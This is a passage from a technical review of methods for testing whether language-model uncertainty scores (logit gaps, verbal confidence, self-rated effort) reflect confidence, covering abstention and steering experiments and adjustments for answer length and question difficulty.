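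Kumaran and colleagues conclude that, in these settings, answer logits are more than preference scores and behave like a reading of an internal decision variable, from which a suitable calculation could recover the probability of being correct. The results support this well for contrast and shape, but less well for size, because of the bias towards "above". Qwen's balance point was at a log size ratio of 0.08 in favour of the lower circle. If its logit gap were Δ − 0.08, with no noise, a lower circle larger by 0.04 would give a gap of −0.04 and a wrong answer, while an upper circle larger by 0.04 would give a gap of −0.12 and a right answer. Right answers would have gaps larger in magnitude at equal strength, and the gap on errors would shrink as strength approached 0.08. A fixed bias can therefore imitate both of the stricter signatures. For Gemma 3, which had a similar bias, the researchers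 redefined correctness relative to the model's own balance point, and the fixed-strength result still held.

The bands may also be too wide, since the strength of the evidence still varies within each one. In the city task, Kumaran and colleagues added the exact population ratio to the regression for Gemma 3 alongside the bands, and the coefficient for the logit gap barely changed, from 0.1218 to 0.1214.

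The signatures also don't show whether the gap measures the probability of being correct or only how much evidence the model has. In the formula above, doubling the noise from σ = 1 to σ = 2 lowers the confidence at a distance of 1 from 0.88 to 0.62. A true confidence score would reflect that drop, but a raw evidence score would stay the same. Distinguishing them requires varying the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength, and these tasks varied the two together. So a logit gap that passes the tests still needs calibration before anyone treats it as a probability.

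### When the folded X does not apply

The test needs evidence that comes in graded amounts and favours one answer or the other. It also needs varied items at each strength, and enough errors on strong evidence to estimate the error line. At 98% accuracy, for example, 1,000 trials yield only about 20 errors.

Kumaran and colleagues found a limit of the method when they tested it on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups of objects are equal in number. They made the questions harder by blurring the images. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no way to derive how a confidence signal should change as blur increases. Adding the logit gap as a predictor alongside blur raised the AUROC for predicting correctness by 0.029 to 0.072. In every comparison they could estimate, the gap still helped after they controlled for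 properties such as the number and crowding of objects. But the error lines were flat in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the other. Kumaran and colleagues say this pattern neither supports nor refutes the confidence account.

A failure can be ambiguous even with graded evidence, because the model may use different evidence from the experimenter's. One example is a memory task that asks which of two items appeared more often during the experiment. A model that can't separate recent familiarity from general familiarity could compute its confidence correctly from the mixture of the two, yet fail the confidence test when the experimenter plots the results against recent exposure alone.

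Most benchmark questions have no evidence scale. For a set of mathematics problems, an analyst can still run the fixed-strength test by comparing several attempts at the same problem, but cannot check for the folded X.

### Do models use confidence when they abstain?

If a model's own decisions still depend on a score after we account for difficulty, the score reflects more than the question itself. In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen its earlier answers and told it to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and the logit gap predicted which ones better than the strength of the evidence (an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.796). But 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct, so Qwen's threshold was far from the one it was told to use.

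Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied abstention on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the researchers measured confidence as the calibrated probability of the chosen option. In the second, they added a fifth option to the same questions, which was to abstain. In the third, they changed the internal state of one model, and in the fourth, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. The main results are for GPT-4o, and those for Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B are similar. It matters that confidence was measured before the models could abstain, because the probability of an answer necessarily falls when a model moves probability to an abstention option.

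The comparison with difficulty used nested regressions, which add one predictor at a time to check whether the fit improves. Difficulty was GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled. Retrievability was the similarity between a question and the Wikipedia summaries that a search returned for it. A third competing predictor was a numerical summary of the question's topic and wording. The table gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC) for each predictor of GPT-4o's abstentions in the second phase. AIC penalises extra predictors, and lower values are better.

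| Predictor used alone | AIC |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 1,227.4 |
| Difficulty | 1,346.6 |
| Retrievability | 1,365.6 |
| Topic and wording | 1,368.2 |

Adding confidence greatly improved the fit of each rival model. Once confidence was in the regression, difficulty was borderline significant (p = 0.053) and retrievability was not significant. The confidence score therefore contained information about abstention that GPT-4o's average success on the question did not.

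GPT-4o's abstentions were still only loosely related to its confidence score, and evidently depended on much else. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for confidence on a separate set of calibration questions. If the AUROC were the same here, and scores for right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, withholding the least confident 56.6% of answers would have raised accuracy on the rest to about 94%.

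The second-phase comparison is a weaker test of difficulty for Gemma because the difficulty scores used for it came from GPT-4o, and the two models' success rates correlated at only 0.44. The control may therefore have left much of Gemma's own difficulty in the confidence score.

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues varied the instructed confidence threshold from 0 to 100%. Confidence and the threshold had effects of similar size on GPT-4o's abstentions (standardised coefficients of 1.09 and 1.03), while difficulty had a much smaller effect (0.05). GPT-4o was again more cautious than instructed. When told to abstain only if its confidence was below about 46%, it still abstained half the time at a measured confidence of 80%.

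### What the steering experiment changed

Regressions can't show that confidence causes abstention, so the third phase used activation steering, adding a pattern to the model's hidden state while it processes a question. The researchers calculated the pattern from 25 questions on which Gemma had much more confidence in its best answer than in abstaining, and 25 on which the difference was small. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added the pattern, or its reverse, on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

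A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, attributed 67.1% of the change to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers. The share was similar when the analysis included question difficulty, at 71.0% with GPT-4o's difficulty scores and 70.5% with Gemma's own. Difficulty could otherwise have explained the result, because easier questions might have shifted more under steering and also led to fewer abstentions.

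These controls adjust the analysis of the effect but don't change the steering pattern. Questions with large confidence margins were probably easier on average, so the pattern may partly represent how easy a question is. It also contains the model's inclination to abstain, because average confidence in abstaining was 0.12 in the high group and 0.27 in the low group. The mediator includes the same quantity, so a pattern that only made the fifth option less attractive would reduce abstention and appear in the analysis as a shift of confidence. The experiment is good evidence that this internal direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents the probability of being correct. A pattern calculated from the first phase, which had no abstention option, would be a cleaner test.

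### Where stated confidence comes from

Another candidate measure is verbal confidence, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. In the abstention study, verbal confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. But verbal confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

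*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how models compute the confidence they state, mostly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might compute it while finishing the answer and store the result. The evidence favours storage at the newline directly after the answer. Steering at that newline changed the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the position where the model states its confidence worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the newline had no effect.

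To check that the newline held more than the content of the answer, the researchers swapped its hidden state between questions. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions of similar confidence caused much less change. The researchers also blocked the final position from reading the question and answer directly, which changed the first word of the confidence report in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking the final position from reading the newline changed that word in about 21% of cases in a short version of the prompt, but had no effect in a longer one, perhaps because the information could travel through the extra words.

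Verbal confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of its variance, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the first word of the answer did not change stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

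The additional variance may not be information about correctness. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, lower than the 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. The swaps don't rule out difficulty either, since a state taken from a low-confidence question probably came from a harder question and could carry information about that difficulty. In a different experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's internal representation with an average over other answers and left the question intact. Stated confidence fell to the lowest level, which shows that the answer matters too, because a score based only on the question would not have changed. The researchers could separate an evaluation of the answer from an estimate of difficulty by swapping states between right and wrong answers to the same question.

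### Self-rated effort: confidence or difficulty?

Models can also rate how much effort a question took. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave 12 models questions from 38 tasks and asked them to rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven qualities after each answer, including effort, ability and confidence. They treated low effort as a prediction of success. For most models, effort or ability predicted correctness better than confidence did. On standard tasks, each model's best rating had a higher AUROC than confidence, by an average of 0.101 for proprietary models and 0.084 for open ones. On hard tasks, the average differences were 0.067 and 0.089, respectively. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results inflates these gains somewhat, but effort was also, on average, the best calibrated and least overoptimistic rating.

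Self-rated effort is different from computational effort. The ratings correlated only weakly with prompt and response length, and they kept their predictive value after controlling for both. They could still reflect either confidence or difficulty. A model might give a high effort rating because it has low confidence in its particular answer, or because it often gets that kind of question wrong.

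Several results are consistent with effort ratings measuring difficulty. The main comparison pooled questions from tasks as different as proverb translation and advanced physics, so a rating that only separated hard kinds of question from easy ones could get a high AUROC, as the task averages did for Hathidara's household agents. Effort was also usually the best predictor on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on recall. Doubt about an answer should matter as much for recall as for reasoning, but failing to remember a fact need not take more work than remembering it.

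Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer two findings as preliminary evidence that effort ratings reflect more than the surface of the task. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and reported effort kept most of its predictive value after controlling for difficulty ratings from an outside source. Neither finding rules out that the effort ratings measure difficulty as defined here. Larger models get fewer of the questions wrong, so the questions are easier for them, and a rating of model-specific difficulty should fall with size. The outside ratings miss this variation because they give every model the same value for a question. The size result does show that effort ratings depend on the model as well as the text of the question.

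Effort's advantage over confidence may also come from ties, which lower the AUROC of coarse scores. If a model rates its confidence at 9 or 10 almost every time, effort could have a higher AUROC just because its ratings use more of the range. An analyst can check this by comparing how widely the two ratings vary.

Asking models to consider effort before answering had mixed results. On hard tasks with an option to abstain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 39.4% of the questions it answered after considering effort, compared with 35.2% after considering confidence. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 27.0% and 27.8%. Better abstention could reflect either the model's confidence or the question's difficulty, since avoiding hard questions also raises accuracy.

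On present evidence, difficulty explains more of the pattern than confidence does, though the ratings may reflect both. Repeated attempts at the same question would separate them. If effort ratings reflect confidence, they should be higher on a model's wrong attempts than on its right ones, whereas ratings of difficulty alone would not distinguish the two (an AUROC of 0.5). The city-population task could also separate the explanations. As the population difference between two cities grows, both predict lower effort ratings on correct answers, but only confidence predicts higher ratings on errors.

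## Adjusting for length and difficulty

Comparing several attempts at the same question holds difficulty fixed, but the attempts can still differ in length. Length can affect both the uncertainty score and the grade, so it often needs a separate adjustment. Whether that adjustment helps depends on why some answers are longer.

### How length enters a probability score

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

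log P(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where x is the question and y_t is the t-th of the answer's T tokens. No probability exceeds 1, so no term in the sum is above zero. Each extra token lowers the total, unless the model was certain of it, and long answers therefore tend to look less certain.

The usual remedy is to divide the sum by T, which gives the average log-probability per token. (Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average.) Division works if the uncertainty is spread evenly over the tokens. Suppose instead that an answer depends on one name with probability 0.3, and every other token has probability 0.99. The total probability is 0.27 for a 10-token answer and 0.18 for a 50-token one, so the longer answer looks less certain. The per-token average (a geometric mean) is 0.88 for the shorter answer and 0.97 for the longer one, which makes the longer answer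 look more certain, even though the model's doubt about the name is the same in both. In general, if the negative log-probability is a + bT, dividing by T leaves b + a/T, which falls with length whenever a is above zero.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) found both trends in real outputs by regressing several uncertainty scores on output length for three models and eight translation datasets. In all 24 combinations, total uncertainty rose with length and the per-token average fell, although the fall was not statistically significant in two. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised news articles, the slope was +0.142 for the total and −0.261 for the average, so dividing by length replaced the upward trend with a steeper downward one.

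Averaging can also hide a single highly uncertain token. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with sharp local peaks were wrong more often. Over four tasks, the total log-probability had a mean AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.719 for the length-normalised version and 0.739 for TokenSAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. If wrong answers tend to be longer, some of the total's AUROC comes from length alone, so these results don't show that the total is a better measure of confidence.

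### When the grader also depends on length

Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 70 of each are correct. The confidence score depends only on length, so every short answer gets the same high score and every long answer gets the same low score. The grader accepts all the correct short answers but rejects 20 of the correct long ones, perhaps because the extra words reduce their overlap with a reference answer.

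| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Graded right | Graded wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Long answers | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

With the true grades, there are 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 70 × 30 = 2,100 of them, and 4,200 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is (2,100 + 2,100) / 8,400 = 0.50, so the score separates right from wrong answers no better than chance. With the grader's labels, there are 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The answer labeled right has the higher score in 70 × 50 = 3,500 of them, and 4,600 are ties, so the AUROC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600 = 0.60. If the grader had instead rejected 10 correct answers of each length, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.50.

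Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. Let A be the true AUROC, q₁ the share of accepted answers that are really right, and q₀ the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the score once the true grade is known, their expression simplifies to

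measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Such errors pull every score towards 0.5 by the same factor. With 20 correct answers rejected at random, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0.75, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would come out as 0.725. In a large enough sample, the scores would stay in the same order as long as q₁ + q₀ is above 1.

The formula fails if the errors are related to the score. A grader that tends to wrongly accept answers with high confidence scores, or wrongly reject those with low ones, inflates the AUROC, and the opposite tendency deflates it. The size of the distortion differs from score to score, so it can change which one looks best. (The proof assumes that no two scores tie. The example has many ties, but counting them as half produces the same kind of bias.)

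To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets, using four models and seven ways of grading the answers. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Counting tokens or characters did about as well as methods designed to measure uncertainty when the grader measured word overlap or similarity of text embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model. On 450 answers that people had also graded, the language models' grades matched the human grades most closely and depended little on answer length.

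Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend language-model graders, but only after checking them against human grades on the same task. They also warn that if the same model computes the uncertainty score and grades the answers, its errors may make the two correlate. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), using graders with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) below 0.3 raised the worst of seven uncertainty scores to between second and fourth place.

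### Holding length fixed

Stratification is the simplest adjustment. The analyst sorts the answers into bands by length, computes the AUROC within each band, and averages the results, weighting each band by its number of right-wrong pairs. In the 200-answer example, "shorter is surer" has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in both bands, even with the biased grader.

The method assumes that length no longer matters within a band. An analyst can test this by calculating the stratified AUROC of length itself. Suppose length alone has an AUROC of 0.65 over all answers and 0.55 within the bands. A score with a stratified AUROC of 0.55 could then be measuring only length.

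Matching avoids the problem of wide bands by comparing right and wrong answers of identical or nearly identical length. It requires no assumption about how the score changes with length. However, it discards answers that have no counterpart of similar length, so the result describes only the lengths at which both right and wrong answers occur. If nearly all the wrong answers are longer than the right ones, little data may be left.

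Partial correlation uses all the data but assumes straight-line relationships. With r_sc for the correlation between score and correctness, and r_sL and r_cL for their correlations with length, the partial correlation is

r = (r_sc − r_sL r_cL) / √((1 − r_sL²)(1 − r_cL²))

Suppose an uncertainty score has a correlation of −0.40 with correctness and 0.60 with length, and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.50. The partial correlation between the score and correctness, controlling for length, is (−0.40 + 0.30) / 0.69, or −0.14, so length could account for most of the apparent relationship. Using ranks instead of raw values somewhat relaxes the assumption that the relationships are linear.

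Regression residuals remove the effect of length from the score only. The analyst fits a curve that predicts the score from length, subtracts the prediction from each score, and computes the AUROC of the residuals. If the curve has the wrong shape, the residuals still depend on length, so plotting them against length is a basic check. The curve should also be fitted on different answers from those used to compute the AUROC.

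These methods can disagree, so a cautious analyst can run more than one. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) introduces known sources of uncertainty into questions about images and tests whether a score separates the altered items from clean ones. For items with an altered image, answer length alone had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 on three models. Semantic entropy, a popular score based on whether repeated answers mean the same thing, had 0.67 to 0.77. The researchers therefore computed each AUROC both for answers of identical length and after removing a fitted length trend, and kept the lower figure. By this measure, the best score on each model still reached 0.77 to 0.81 for items with altered text.

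### A separate intercept for each question

Difficulty needs stronger treatment than length because most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

AUROC_pooled = λ AUROC_within + (1 − λ) AUROC_between

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. For a score that depends only on the question, AUROC_within is 0.5. If there is only one attempt per question, λ is zero, and the pooled figure contains no comparison with difficulty held fixed.

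Even with repeated attempts, λ, the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question, is usually small. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs compared different questions. The gap between the top logits had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 almost entirely reflected comparisons between different questions.

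The difference can be even larger. Bulut rebuilt a published type of test that predicts success from a model's hidden state early in its reasoning. At the fourth token, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496, no better than chance. A measure of difficulty that ignored the trace reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1.

To adjust for difficulty and length together, the analyst can fit a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each question:

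log-odds of a correct answer = α_q + β s_qj + γ log L_qj

Here s_qj and L_qj are the score and length of attempt j at question q. The intercept α_q absorbs everything shared by all attempts at that question, including its difficulty, topic and usual answer length. The coefficient β measures whether the score separates right from wrong attempts at the same question, with length held fixed.

With few attempts per question, an ordinary logistic regression exaggerates β, because it has to estimate each intercept from very little data. With two attempts each, it doubles β. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by removing the intercepts. For one right attempt R and one wrong attempt W at a question, it models the probability that R is the right one as

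1 / (1 + exp(−β(s_R − s_W) − γ(log L_R − log L_W)))

and α_q cancels out.

This statistical model assumes that a question is equally difficult on every attempt and that β and γ are the same for all questions. Questions that the tested model always gets right or always gets wrong don't contribute to the estimates, so the result describes only questions of intermediate difficulty. Attempts may also differ in how probable their outputs were, which requires a separate control.

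The attempts should all come from one model. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates uncertainty from the text of a response, reports a within-question AUROC of 0.726 on 397 questions where several models disagreed. A score based only on the question could not achieve this, because it would be the same for every response. But difficulty, as defined here, depends on the model, so a score could still get a high AUROC by separating stronger models' responses from weaker models' responses.

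Replacing the intercepts with a measured success rate is a weaker control, since the rate is itself an estimate. The rate can also mislead when analysts compute it from the other attempts, as they often do to avoid using an attempt's own grade. If six of ten attempts at a question are right, the others' success rate is 5/9 for each right attempt and 6/9 for each wrong one. The calculation alone therefore makes the question look easier for the wrong attempts than for the right ones.

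### UNCERTAINTY-LINE

UNCERTAINTY-LINE is a ready-made version of the residual method. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line to a set of outputs, û = α|y| + β, where |y| is the output's length, and subtract the prediction from each new score:

adjusted u = u − û

This version needs no grades, and they use it for translation, where they take quality to be largely independent of length. For summaries and mathematics problems, where quality does vary with length, they fit a second line, q̂, that predicts quality from length, and use

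adjusted u = u − û − q̂

Subtracting predicted quality restores the part of the length trend that reflects quality. For example, if longer solutions are more often wrong, they keep a higher uncertainty.

The main measure was the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks how average quality rises as a user discards the most uncertain outputs. A random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For translations graded with the COMET metric, the ratio rose by an average of 0.09 for total log-probability, 0.08 for average token entropy and 0.05 for perplexity. The largest improvements came where the raw score performed poorly. On Finnish-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the ratio for total log-probability rose from 0.19 to 0.47. The ratio hardly changed for a score based on word overlap among repeated samples, because that score's length trend was already weak.

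On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average gain was 0.09 for perplexity but about zero for total log-probability. Longer solutions were less accurate on this dataset, yet perplexity gave them lower uncertainty, while total log-probability correctly gave them higher uncertainty. Some of the gain for perplexity may therefore come from q̂, which predicts accuracy and was fitted on graded answers that the unadjusted scores did not use. A fairer baseline would combine the raw score with length in a regression fitted on the same grades.

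Vashurin and colleagues list three limitations. The relationships may not be linear, the second version needs some graded examples, and the analyst must know beforehand whether quality depends on length. They also tried fitting curves to the translation data. For Llama, cubic fits did about as well as linear ones, while quadratic fits were often worse for the per-token scores.

The assumption about translation is weaker than they suggest. They describe the trends in quality as mostly insignificant, but 45 of the 72 slopes in their results are significant at the 5% level. Most are small compared with the trend in total log-probability, but some are as large as those in perplexity. The metrics may also have a length bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found one in metrics that estimate translation quality, and reduced it for longer texts by training a metric to predict errors per unit of length.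 If the quality metric is biased, adjusting a confidence score to agree better with it does not necessarily make the score a better measure of confidence.

### A correlation that changed sign

The choice of adjustment can determine the direction of a result, as it did in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. The study measured the path of a model's hidden states rather than its confidence, but the statistical problem is the same. A path's directness is the distance between its start and end divided by the distance travelled. A wandering path becomes less direct as it gets longer, and harder problems led to longer traces.

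The researchers ran each model five times on 500 competitive programming problems and estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. They then regressed directness on the logarithm of trace length, separately for each model and layer, and correlated the residuals with difficulty. On the programming problems, this adjustment changed the median correlation for the six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41. The adjusted median was only +0.05 on mathematics. It was +0.26 on logic puzzles, but models without reasoning training had almost the same figure, +0.24.

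The ranking of individual models depended on the adjustment. Replacing the logarithm of length with one over the square root of length ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length produced an order unrelated to the original (−0.003), and matching within length bins largely reversed the original order (−0.62). The gap between reasoning models and their counterparts on programming problems remained under all four methods but varied in size, so its existence is better supported than the exact value of +0.41.

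When length explains nearly all the variation in a measure, so little remains after adjusting for length that a modest change in one correlation, or a slight error in the fitted length curve, can reverse the sign of the measure's correlation with difficulty. Suppose directness correlates at −0.73 with difficulty and −0.95 with length. If length and difficulty correlate at 0.85, removing a linear length trend from directness changes its correlation with difficulty from −0.73 to +0.25. If they correlate at 0.75, the result is −0.06.

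### When adjusting removes the signal

Length is a nuisance if it comes from the format of the answer, but a model may also write more because it is unsure. Suppose the model's doubt D and the format effect F are independent, each with variance 1, and an uncertainty score U is the sum of doubt and length L, so U = D + L.

If format (F) alone determines length (L), then L = F. The correlation between the score and doubt (D) is 0.71, and regressing out length raises it to 1 because only D is left. If doubt also lengthens the answer, then L = D + F. The raw correlation is 0.89, and regressing out length lowers it to 0.71. The score rises with length in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from that trend alone which case applies.

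Work on reward models, which score answers to train other models, has run into a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that attempts to remove a preference for long answers often overcorrect, leaving models that penalise length. It aims only to stop equally correct answers from getting different rewards just because one is longer, which is a narrower goal than making rewards independent of length. The researchers test this by making mathematics answers more verbose without changing the result.

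The padding test described in *U-Space* measures how much length alone changes an uncertainty score. The analyst can then subtract only that effect, rather than the whole trend between length and score in natural outputs, which may also reflect the model's doubt. This assumes that padding affects the score in the same way as the extra words a model writes unprompted.

Without such an experiment, adjusting for length is justified only if three conditions hold. First, length must affect the score or the grade for reasons unrelated to confidence, or share a cause with them, such as the type of task. Second, confidence must not affect length. Third, the adjustment must not create a new bias, which can happen if doubt and difficulty both lengthen answers. Among answers of equal length, those to easy questions will then tend to involve more doubt, because something other than difficulty made them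 long. Adding a separate intercept for each question removes this bias.

If the score under test is length itself, as in work on reasoning traces, adjusting for length leaves nothing to test, because any function of length gets an AUROC of 0.5 among answers of equal length. The analyst should instead compare attempts at the same question.

Adjusting for the question is safer in this respect, because the question is fixed before the attempt begins, so the model's confidence in that attempt can't change it. But the adjustment discards information about which questions are hard, which is useful to someone deciding which answers to check. For them, the pooled AUROC is the relevant figure if future questions have a similar mix of difficulty. Supporting the claim that the score reflects confidence in a particular attempt requires the within-question AUROC.

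Analysts should report both the raw and the adjusted result, along with the AUROC of length alone and the form of the adjustment. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* also recommends reporting both results and checking whether the residuals still depend on length. The true contribution of confidence may not lie between the two results, because fitting the wrong curve or omitting a common cause can bias the adjusted result in either direction. If an AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.55 after adjustment for length, the score may have reflected format, or doubt may have made the answers longer. A padding experiment could help distinguish these explanations, but a more elaborate regression on the same answers could not.

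## Controlling for outputs the model prefers less

Suppose a model answers B less often than A, and uses more computation on average when it answers B. It may be choosing B mostly on close questions, where it has no strong preference and any answer takes more computation. High effort would then be at least a sign that the model's state did not clearly favour one answer. But B may instead take more computation than A even on the same question, in which case high effort may only reflect which answer the model gave. An instruction to give a disfavoured answer would then make the model look unsure even if it had no doubt about the right one.

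### Response times in people

Psychologists and economists have had the same problem with human response times. Several argued that if people choose one kind of option faster than another, the fast choice is intuitive and the slow one deliberate. This is a reverse inference, from a measurement back to the mental process behind it. For instance, Rand, Greene and Nowak found in 2012 that people who decided quickly in a cooperation game gave more to their group, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive.

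Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that response time also depends on preference strength. People decide slowly when two options are about equally attractive, and faster as the difference grows, whichever option they favour. They will therefore choose ale quickly in an experiment that pairs good ales with cheap bourbons, and bourbon quickly in one that pairs cheap ales with good bourbons.

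Their first dataset came from a dictator game, in which 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. The selfish option always gave more to the person choosing, and the pro-social option gave more to the stranger. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds and pro-social ones 3,100. But people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more often someone chose it, the slower their pro-social choices were relative to their selfish ones (a correlation of 0.6). Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person valued money for the stranger, and used this to calculate the difference in value between the two options on each trial. Once the regression included that difference, the type of choice had no detectable effect on response time (p = 0.38).

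In the second dataset, 41 people each made 216 choices between $25 now and a larger amount later. They took the immediate money 53% of the time, and immediate and delayed choices took about equally long (1,169 and 1,229 milliseconds, p = 0.15). Krajbich and colleagues then kept only 140 trials per person, on which the immediate money was comparatively attractive. In these trials, people took it 68% of the time, and immediate choices were faster than delayed ones (1,152 versus 1,257 milliseconds, p = 0.03). To control for preference strength, the researchers converted each delayed amount x into a present value, x / (1 + kt), where t is the delay in days and k is the person's discount rate. For someone with k = 0.01, $50 in 100 days is worth $25 now. With this control, choice type no longer had a significant effect on response time (p = 0.81).

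The third experiment changed preference strength directly instead of adjusting for it. In groups of four, 175 students each received 40 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pot. Every group member got back 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units for each unit in the pot. Each student made one decision at each of these rates. Rand, Greene and Nowak had used the 0.5 rate.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of students | Slower half |
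|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

If cooperation were simply the faster response, the faster half would have contributed more in every row. They did so only when contributing was the more attractive choice. (The difference in the middle row was not significant.)

These results show that a difference in average response time is poor evidence about the process behind a choice, but they don't show that every choice takes the same effort when preference strength is held constant. The dictator game regression had only 25 people, and it compared selfish choices with pro-social ones, not each person's usual choice with their unusual one. If people are slower to make choices that are unusual for them, the delays for generous and selfish people partly cancel in that comparison.

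Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, found evidence for such an effect. They used the diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence:

R_{t+1} = R_t + v + s_t

Here v is the average push towards one option and s_t is random noise. The person chooses one option if the total reaches an upper threshold a, and the other if it reaches 0. If the total starts halfway between them, the average decision time is the same whichever option the person chooses, but a stronger preference shortens it. With a = 2 and a noise variance of 1 per unit of time, the average time in the continuous version is 1.00 when v is 0 and 0.76 when v is 1. When v is 1, the person chooses the favoured option 88% of the time.

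Moving the starting point toward the more usual choice makes the less usual one take longer on the same question. If the total starts 0.25 closer to the upper threshold, the model takes 0.81 on average to reach that threshold and 1.15 to reach the other, even with v = 0.

To test for a biased starting point, Chen and Krajbich had 102 people make 200 dictator-game choices each, some within two seconds and some after having to wait ten seconds. Time pressure gives people less time to weigh evidence, so without a starting bias it should move everyone closer to choosing each option 50% of the time. Instead, generous people became more generous under pressure and selfish people more selfish, as expected if each person started out leaning towards their usual choice. People therefore take longer to decide when the options are close in value, and can also take longer to make a choice that is unusual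 for them.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers many questions with the options A and B. On half of them, it picks A 95% of the time, and every answer costs one unit whichever option it picks. On the other half, it picks each option equally often, and every answer costs two units. The average costs are

A: (0.475 × 1 + 0.25 × 2) / 0.725 = 1.34

B: (0.025 × 1 + 0.25 × 2) / 0.275 = 1.91

where 0.475, for example, is the share of all answers that are A on a clear question. B looks about 42% more expensive, although the cost never depends on the choice. The gap arises because 91% of the B answers come from close questions, compared with 34% of the A answers.

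Now suppose B's value really is 0.5 higher than A's on every question. B's average rises to 2.41, and the pooled gap, calculated from the unrounded averages, is 1.06, more than twice the true difference. Comparing A and B on the same question gives 0.5 for both kinds of question.

Pooling can also hide the extra effort an answer takes. If the model picks B instead of A 95% of the time on the clear questions, and B still takes an extra 0.5, then B averages 1.84 and A averages 1.91, so B appears to take slightly less effort than A.

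### Improbable outputs in language models

The clearest evidence that models reason longer when their output is improbable comes from o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model from 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on four tasks: decoding simple ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words in a sentence with the ones before them, and reversing lists of words. The correct answers ranged from likely to unlikely strings of words. OpenAI hid the reasoning trace but reported its length. On all four tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was an unlikely string. A search for replications with later reasoning models found none.

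These comparisons are between different puzzles, so they can't separate the effort of producing an output from the difficulty of the question. On the ciphers, the model got puzzles with unlikely answers wrong more often, with 92% accuracy for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. An unlikely string, like a rare word, also isn't necessarily an output the model prefers less in that context.

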